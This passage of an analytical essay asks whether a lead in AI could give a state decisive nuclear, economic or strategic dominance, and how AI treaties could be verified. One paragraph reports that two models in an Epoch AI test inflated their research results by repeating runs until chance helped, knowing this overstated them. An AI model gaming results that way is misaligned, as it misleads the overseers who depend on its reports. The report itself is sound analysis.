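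Fearon also stresses that a disarming strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together under real conditions. If 1,000 steps were essential and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the whole attack would have only a 37 percent chance of succeeding. This exaggerates the problem, because a good plan would have backups for many of the steps. But the attacker could only estimate how much the backups helped, and any precise figure from an AI would be based on models of a war that has never happened.

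### Is a 95 percent effective strike good enough?

Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, sums up the interview with a hypothetical strike that destroys 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal. The remaining 5 percent could still do terrible damage to the United States, and most leaders wouldn't take that risk.

China has about 600 warheads, so if 5 percent survived a first strike, it would have 30 left. Pimpale argues that the first strike doesn't have to be perfect, because missile defences could intercept the surviving warheads. The next table shows how many warheads would get through on average if China tried to fire everything it had left. The success rates are illustrative.

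| Share destroyed in the first strike | No missile defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

A defence that stopped 90 percent of a full Chinese attack would let 60 warheads through, but after a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of China's warheads, it would let through three. This combined effect is the strongest part of Pimpale's case, and critics who show that each part of the plan would fail on its own haven't fully answered it.

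Even so, three is an average. If each of 30 warheads had an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 96 percent. With the best figures in the table, that chance would still be about 6 percent. Interception failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a decoy that fooled one interceptor might fool all of them.

Current defences are far from these levels, and Pimpale himself calls them grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. He thinks AI could make it affordable to put around 100,000 more in space. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take over 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop one North Korean missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet when it was launched. If the number needed grows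 in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place. That might be enough to stop what was left of an arsenal after a successful first strike, but it wouldn't stop a large, intact arsenal.

Better missile defence would also encourage rivals to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defence.

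Nuclear strategists disagree about how much damage would be too much, which is a political question. Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons if the other 10 percent can still devastate the attacker. The US government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the government's view, a strike could be worth considering in a desperate crisis even if it would probably fail to disarm the enemy completely. It would still be a poor way to achieve the easy and permanent dominance that Aschenbrenner describes.

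Winter-Levy also doubts that a government with such an ability would use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't accept a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Experts and officials often draw on this period when thinking about superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. This history is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the United States had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948 and couldn't have been sure of winning with them. Pimpale adds that a state able to disarm its rivals could get much of what it wanted through threats alone.

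### How much time would a rival have?

Most of these obstacles depend on the threatened state having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast one state's progress in AI turns into a military advantage with how fast other states can adapt. If they adapt more slowly, even for a year or two, a nuclear power could be vulnerable until it catches up. He and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could change their conclusion, but they expect military testing and government decisions to remain slow even then, particularly when a mistake could mean nuclear war.

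A rival would notice a state building thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors, and could start on countermeasures before they were finished. But Winter-Levy points out that it might not notice if the state used better AI to analyse intelligence it was already collecting. That makes a sudden improvement in finding hidden weapons more dangerous than an equally large improvement in shooting down missiles.

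According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, nuclear weapons mainly provide time. While an attacker remains unsure of success, the threatened state can invest in better ways to retaliate, which create new uncertainty and give it more time. But the essay argues that only a state with strong AI of its own can keep doing this, because otherwise the attacker will eventually find an answer to every countermeasure.

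The essay's verdict therefore depends on the rival:

- Against China, it thinks the United States would probably fail even if it reached AGI first. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it can use its own AI to strengthen its forces and expand its industry.
- Russia has a much larger arsenal and almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay expects it to decline economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse, much as the Soviet Union was.
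- Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons to destroy and depend more on trade with the leading states, so they would be easier to disarm or coerce.

The prediction about Russia seems too confident. North Korea's government has outlasted decades of poverty and isolation, and Fearon's auction suggests that a declining nuclear power could still resist demands that threatened its survival. A stronger state might get around this by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. The essay considers this approach but notes that it is very hard to predict which demand would provoke a nuclear war.

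A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might also protect it in dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the state could let more people order a launch, in case an attack killed the president, or build a system that launched automatically unless someone kept stopping it. Either step would make the state harder to disarm but more likely to start a nuclear war by accident. They conclude that if AGI does threaten nuclear deterrence, everyone will be in danger, whoever wins the race.

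The essay's reasoning about China matters most for an agreement to limit AI, because the United States and China would be the most important parties to one. Each is also better placed than any other country to stop the other from disarming it. To gain a decisive advantage over the other, either would need not just a better model but a lead so large and long-lasting that the other country's AI could no longer help protect its nuclear forces.

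## Could a lead in AI be permanent?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped to shorten it. A lead in AI might end the same way, even if it were decisive while it lasted. To become permanent, the lead would have to grow faster than rivals could copy it, or its holder would have to use it to gain something they couldn't copy. Whether a lead would be permanent matters to a state deciding whether to sign an agreement, because a state that expects to recover from being cheated can still threaten to retaliate later.

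### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could grow until every other economy was tiny beside its own. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries, some of them nuclear-armed, would use force to stop this.

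If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio forever. Davidson thinks AGI would probably make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. A country can't quickly produce more workers today, but with AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work, and these would produce more output to spend. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

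Davidson illustrates the argument with a formula for output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The table below uses illustrative numbers, with the leader starting at 60 percent of world output and k set to 0.0005.

| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest of the world | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
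|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4.3% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% |

The formula can't hold much past year 33, because it makes the leader's output infinite a few months later. But if growth kept accelerating long enough, a modest lead could turn into almost complete economic dominance.

Under the formula, the rest of the world follows exactly the same path as the leader about 17 years later, so it reaches the leader's starting output of 60 in year 17. The gap in output keeps widening, but the lag in years stays the same. If growth eventually stops at some technological limit, the rest of the world reaches that limit about 17 years after the leader, and the gap closes.

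The example also treats the two economies as self-contained. Countries that trade grow together, so Davidson compares trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

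Davidson thinks this is within reach. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

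No country makes everything it needs, however. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and a United States cut off from trade would have to work out for itself how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and a fast-growing economy would recover quickly. An economy that doubles every 30 years would need 48 years to recover, but one that doubles every year would need only 19 months. The leader might not have to break off trade at all if threatening to do so won it better terms. The argument assumes that every country loses equally, though, and a leader that relied more than its rivals on imported parts could lose its majority.

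A bloc that outgrew the world would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer that no group break away in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome their reluctance, and a single country wouldn't have the problem, because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

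### Making a temporary lead permanent

Davidson's second argument is that a country could keep its lead despite the technological limit. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with a temporary lead could use it to claim energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system, and it would still have them after its rivals had learned everything it knew.

Suppose the leader in the table claims these resources in year 30, when it has 86 percent of world output, and gets 86 percent of them. The rest of the world will still have only 14 percent of the energy even if it matches the leader's technology 17 years later. Claiming resources in proportion to output stops the others from catching up, though it doesn't make the leader any more dominant. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, even a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with more than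 90 percent of the resources. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether the first to arrive could take that much.

This is the most speculative part of the essay. Nobody can yet collect energy in space on anything like this scale, and rivals that understood the stakes would have a strong reason to interfere while they still could. Davidson suggests the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, but the promise would have to bind every later government for as long as the imbalance lasted.

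Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it plausible but unlikely. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled only once a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have less than $2 trillion by then and would need almost nine years to overtake everyone else. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company's AI might already be well beyond AGI when the company started to build.

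### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson's argument depends on growth becoming superexponential. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks more generally when an early lead in AGI starts to reinforce itself until rivals can no longer compete. Sytsma calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage and distinguishes it from a *first-mover advantage*, a head start that may fade.

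The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Better AI gets wider use, and wider use teaches developers how to improve it. Both bring in income that pays for more chips and data centres. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in the technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × gap in actual use
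- change in the gap in intended use = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × gap in intended use − a penalty if hardware can't keep up
- change in the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λₕ × hardware gap

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means they are level. The three λ terms describe how each gap would change if the other gaps had no effect on it. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. If λₓ is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves every five years. A positive λₓ means a lead in technology widens by itself, because better AI is better at building AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

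A lead can also grow without one. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. Suppose λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so each gap would close on its own. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, because wider use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away by a third route, spending its higher income on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford.

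Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table shows the results after 20 years.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs with a hundredfold income gap, fast investment | The same, slow investment |
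|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 21% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 21% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly affected how often the follower caught up. In the rest of the runs, the gap was on course to keep widening but had not reached a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader in these runs was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower, which few people would call dominance.

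The table's 79 percent figure mostly reflects the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so it is not the chance that a lead in AGI will keep growing. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about five runs in eight. With the other ranges in the model, a positive λₓ always makes the gap widen. In the remaining runs, the follower caught up slightly more than half the time.

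The same parameter largely determines how extreme the dominance gets. Nearly four-fifths of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the runs without one. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Investment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove two.

Sytsma had no historical data for the upper limit of 0.5 and calculated it from an estimate that better software doubles the effective computing power available to AI every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. Half of the extra progress is assumed to count towards the quality of technology, and a quarter of the resulting advantage to survive imitation by rivals.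 This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. If only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1. The result is the speed at which the gap would widen, but the model multiplies that speed by the size of the gap, so a large lead grows faster than the original estimate implies.

The model leaves out other things that could help a follower. It keeps the λ terms constant, though a country further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would stop growing at some very large size. The model also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and that the leader never loses control of it.

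Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The more effective response was a package of restrictions on the leader's computing power and supply chains. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 percent of cases with one. Even the strongest version prevented the gap in only 12 percent of cases with an intelligence explosion. A follower that wants to use such restrictions therefore has to act early, when it has the least evidence that it needs them.

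### Imitation, leaks and theft

Davidson is least sure whether a leader could keep its technology to itself. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt technologies that others had developed. Britain tried to prevent such copying during the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but machines and workers got out anyway.

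AI has spread quickly too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when more computation was used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A rival can also buy access to the leader's model and train its own on the answers, or buy one of the leader's robots and take it apart.

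Open-weight models make copying unnecessary because their developers publish the parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models, and no government can recall them. A leader can keep its best models private to protect its lead, but any country with enough chips can still run the best model that anyone has released.

Commercial pressure would spread the technology further. AGI would provide a lot of mental work, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. If several American companies compete for this business, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots are in Germany, and the next generation of robots builds on them. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very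 profitable sales, which might then go to Chinese competitors.

Davidson can imagine two situations in which a government would make the effort. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian states, as they have started to do by restricting exports of AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

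In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a reason to think copying would be too slow. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years could matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. Spies in an AI race might have only a few months to steal from a single company, whereas spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy. They would still have to get hired and win trust at the usual human pace while an automated laboratory kept working. If stealing and understanding a secret takes a year, and the leader's research is going ten times faster than before, the secret is out of date by ten years of progress at the old pace.

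This reply is weaker if the spies can steal the automated researcher itself. A thief who copied the leader's best model could use it immediately and would no longer be limited to the speed of human researchers. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a similar scale, so controls on chips might protect a lead better than controls on information.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 90 secret ideas and its rival discovers 30 a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival's research then goes ten times faster, it finds 300 a year and needs less than four months to catch up. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 900 secret ideas.

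Kokotajlo uses the analogy of two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as the rest of the world stays 17 years behind in Davidson's formula. If the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, it is as if 90 percent of the acceleration came from a wind that blows on both cars equally, and its lead in time becomes much smaller.

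He concluded that a decisive lead is unlikely if many projects contribute to progress. But he still thought a company responsible for 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably gain one. He also still expected spying to speed up less than the technology, but was unsure whether this would be enough to protect a lead.

### How far ahead are the leaders now?

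The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. This gap is far shorter than the two or three years that Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires if military research goes ten times faster.

Released models are an unreliable guide, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show a gap between GPT-6.2, its latest public model, and one it uses internally. If American companies' public models were six months ahead of Chinese ones, the real lead would be ten months if the American companies held their models back four months longer than the Chinese companies did, and two months if the Chinese companies held theirs back four months longer. An outside government can't easily tell which is the case, and this uncertainty may worry it more than a known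 gap would.

American AI companies' leads over one another have been short. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, compares the scores of each company's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it moved ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it caught up and took the lead, so OpenAI's advantage from a major new method lasted roughly a year. Chinese companies may need longer to catch up, because export controls limit their access to chips and they can't hire as easily from American laboratories.

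The companies act as if information alone could help their rivals. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published data on the company's progress but acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

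### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Pachocki's data cover 13 models and measure *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

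The bend in the trend could be the start of an intelligence explosion or ordinary progress after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another pseudonymous comment thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, around when the trend bends, OpenAI finished a model that its president described as the result of two years of research. On this account, human researchers did much of the work earlier, and OpenAI benefited from all of it at once.

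Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mainly because of later training. The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when the trend in loss broke but two broader measures of capability showed no matching break, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the gap.

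EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI might account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed. Nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning models that OpenAI had received a year earlier.

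*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do the research alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

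Both models also overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. A laboratory that relied on such a model for research would have to check everything the model reported. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but they still failed to match it.

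The experiment used only one research problem, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the result could soon be out of date. But it fits another Epoch AI test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which none of six models met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. An AI can write code and run experiments well enough to double a laboratory's pace while people still choose the ideas and check the results. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. This kind of help could speed up a leader's progress without producing the self-reinforcing lead of Sytsma's intelligence explosion.

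It could also help the leader's rivals. Any developer who can buy access to the best public models, or download open-weight ones, gets part of the same speed-up, like the wind in Kokotajlo's example. Only unreleased models and secret methods help the leader alone. OpenAI's figures cover a single company, so they can't be used to work out how much of the speed-up the leader keeps to itself. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But as Mowshowitz notes, losses are hard to compare between companies because training data and the way models divide up text differ.

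Even if the acceleration were widely shared, it would make a lead of a given length more valuable. A rival six months behind OpenAI would have trailed by about 0.011 in loss at OpenAI's old pace and would trail by 0.078 at the new one, although it would still need only six months to reach OpenAI's present level.

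## What would a state gain by breaking an AI agreement, and how fast?

A state that cheats on an AI agreement may gain less than one that races in the open. If it cheats in secret, it can use only the chips and people it can hide. If it breaks the agreement openly, its rivals can start racing too. Secrecy also rules out most of the commercial reward. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a report series on controls built into AI chips that a company couldn't release a model it had trained in secret without revealing that it had done so.

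A government could benefit from a forbidden model without selling it to anyone. It could use the model to break into foreign networks, design weapons or speed up its next round of AI research, and it might keep all of this hidden for some time. The safety of the other parties then depends on how far the government gets before they can stop it.

### Breakout, detection and response

*Breakout time* is the time from the start of a violation to the point where it yields a decisive result. An agreement is safe against a particular violation if

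detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side has enough evidence to act. Response time runs from then until the other side's measures prevent the decisive result, so it includes any months officials spend arguing about the evidence. Arms controllers reason the same way about nuclear weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often inspectors have to check on it.

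The examples below are in months. The 24 months of military work are the low end of Pimpale's estimate of how long it would take to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Violation | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run, then slow military work | 12 to build a hidden data centre + 4 to train + 24 = 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
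| Secret training run that quickly yields a decisive cyber weapon | 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 | 18 | 12 | −11 |
| Keeping a secret copy of a banned model, then slow military work | 24 | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Open withdrawal from a pause, with chips intact | 4 to train + 24 = 28 | 0 | 2 | 26 |

In both examples of a secret training run, the other side finds out two months after the model is ready. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this is too late to count as a warning, because the state has already trained the model and may have copied it. That seems right if the model quickly yields a decisive weapon. If the state still needs two years of military work to get that weapon, the other side has time to act.

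A violator that keeps a copy of an old model saves 16 months of building and training. If military work is slow, that saving is enough to make an otherwise safe agreement unsafe.

Open withdrawal looks harmless by comparison if both sides have similar numbers of chips, as the two-month response assumes, because the other side knows at once and can restart its own programme. If the state that withdraws has five times as many chips, its rival could fall behind even after restarting immediately, and would need some other response. Aarne and Petrie also warn of a "compute overhang", in which both sides come out of a long pause with large stocks of chips that they could suddenly turn to forbidden work. The new race could be faster and more dangerous for both than the old one, even if the agreement had protected each side from the other's withdrawal.

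A single detection time also leaves out luck. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project. If the military work is slow, they have 28 months to find it and about a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the project leads quickly to a cyber weapon, they have seven months and a 48 percent chance of missing it. To reduce that to 5 percent, they would need about a 35 percent chance of finding the project each month.

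### How would other states find out?

Governments can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission, using satellite images, information about power supplies, and spies. Harack and colleagues conclude that these methods can't reliably check compliance with rules on AI, because they seldom show what the chips in a building are computing. Finding that out requires the cooperation of the state under inspection.

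Their main proposal works in two stages:

1. Equipment in each data centre makes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data and code that its chips use. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets the owner prove later that it has handed over the originals.
2. The owner sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected. Computers there check whether the work broke the rules and report only the result.

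Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install add-on equipment for the first stage in as little as several months. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace much of the existing stock. Either way, serious work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale inspections. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise thinks states need significant progress in research and development before they can be confident about compliance.

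Once such a system is running, it might detect a violation on a declared chip almost immediately. Undeclared chips are harder to rule out, because a state can't easily prove that it has shown inspectors everything. Harack and colleagues suggest counting chips. The world's supply is limited, so the more chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any secret project has to be.

The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for training runs of different sizes. The times are for chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 achieves in practice. Newer chips are several times faster.

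| Size of training run | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Suppose the world had 10 million such chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them. If one state held the rest, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If inspectors could account for 99.9 percent, the same run would take ten months, giving them much longer to find it.

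A state might also hide a large run in declared data centres by splitting it into many small jobs, each below the limit. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could deal with this by checking small jobs at random. If a state split its run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors checked 1 percent of all jobs, they would almost certainly pick at least one of the 1,000, but they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

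### How the terms change the gain from cheating

A state with 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in three days. It would gain little if the other parties still had their old models, since even DeepSeek-V3 took more computation than the limit allows, and it would need a far larger run to get ahead. But if the others had deleted their old models, even a small violation could put it in front.

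Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a treaty allowing a country 100 nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a rival that has 100 of its own. A high limit on AI would have the same advantage. A state that cheated would need a very large hidden data centre to get well ahead of what the agreement allowed, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it.

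But a high limit also leaves every party with advanced models and the chips to run them, so any of them could reach a decisive system sooner after withdrawing. A low limit keeps everyone further from such a system, unless better training methods make up for the reduced computing power, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

What happens to the chips may matter more than the numerical limit in the treaty. A state that has kept its chips can start training within weeks of withdrawing. If the parties have destroyed most of their chips and closed the factories that made them, a violator would first have to rebuild the industry, which would take years and be hard to hide. But the same measure would slow the other side's response, since it would have to rebuild too.

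Models are harder to get rid of than chips. A trained model is a set of computer files, and Harack and colleagues note that it is difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a piece of data. A treaty that relies on deleting models therefore favors whoever secretly keeps one. One remedy is to let all the main parties keep or share the same models, so that a hidden copy gives no extra advantage. Another is to control the chips needed to run a model at large scale.

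### Checking the rules or building them into the chips

An agreement could go beyond inspections and make some violations physically difficult. Aarne and Petrie examine *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, a proposed system that places a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip. In one version, the processor only proves what the chip has done. In the other, it also stops the chip from doing anything the parties have forbidden, such as training a model above a certain size.

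Built-in limits lengthen the breakout time, because a violator has to defeat them before it can start. But they may also lengthen the response time. If a state secretly found a way around the limits, they would still restrict its rival's chips. All parties would have to sign any change to the rules, so the violator could block an update that lifted the limits on its rival's chips. Under an agreement that relies on inspections alone, the rival could abandon the limits as soon as it learned of the violation.

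For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on inspections would probably be more stable. They make an exception for a violation that could bring a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could respond. If important states believed this was possible, agreements based only on inspections would become "unstable and dangerous", and built-in limits would be safer.

Aarne and Petrie did not find such a violation plausible in April 2025, because if inspectors could see it almost as it happened, the violator might have only hours to complete its decisive action. This is a good argument for chips that inspectors monitor, but it doesn't cover a hidden data centre, which might run for months before anyone noticed. It also depends on a government acting on the first alarm.

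They also use a simple model to estimate how tempting a violation would be. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth *v*, and losing it is worth 0. A race has a chance *c* of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth 0 to both. If the first state to break the agreement would win with probability *w*, it has no reason to do so as long as

v × (1 − c) × w < 1.

If *v* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 percent, a state should break the agreement only when doing so would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance below that.

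The result depends heavily on *v*. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Two evenly matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning even if detection is instant, so faster inspections can't push *w* much below that. With *c* at 10 percent, both states would rather race than keep the agreement once winning is worth more than about 2.2, however good the inspectors are. Aarne and Petrie say that *v* might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that values gaining territory and resources as much as keeping what it has. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the lower value for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has. Their model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which they acknowledge makes breaking the agreement look somewhat less tempting.

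Built-in limits are also vulnerable to tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for it. This would have about a 63 percent chance of catching a state that had secretly altered 1,000 devices, but less than a 10 percent chance if the state had altered only 100. A hundred chips are far too few for a large training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

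### Would inspections expose a state to attack?

Most arms races would cost both sides less if they agreed to stop, but states rarely agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view, because a state could always let inspectors see enough to prove that it was complying. An agreement has to be transparent enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

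Their main example is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and both it and the United States would have been better off if Iraq could have proved this. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Saddam obstructed them, and American officials took this as evidence that he had something to hide.

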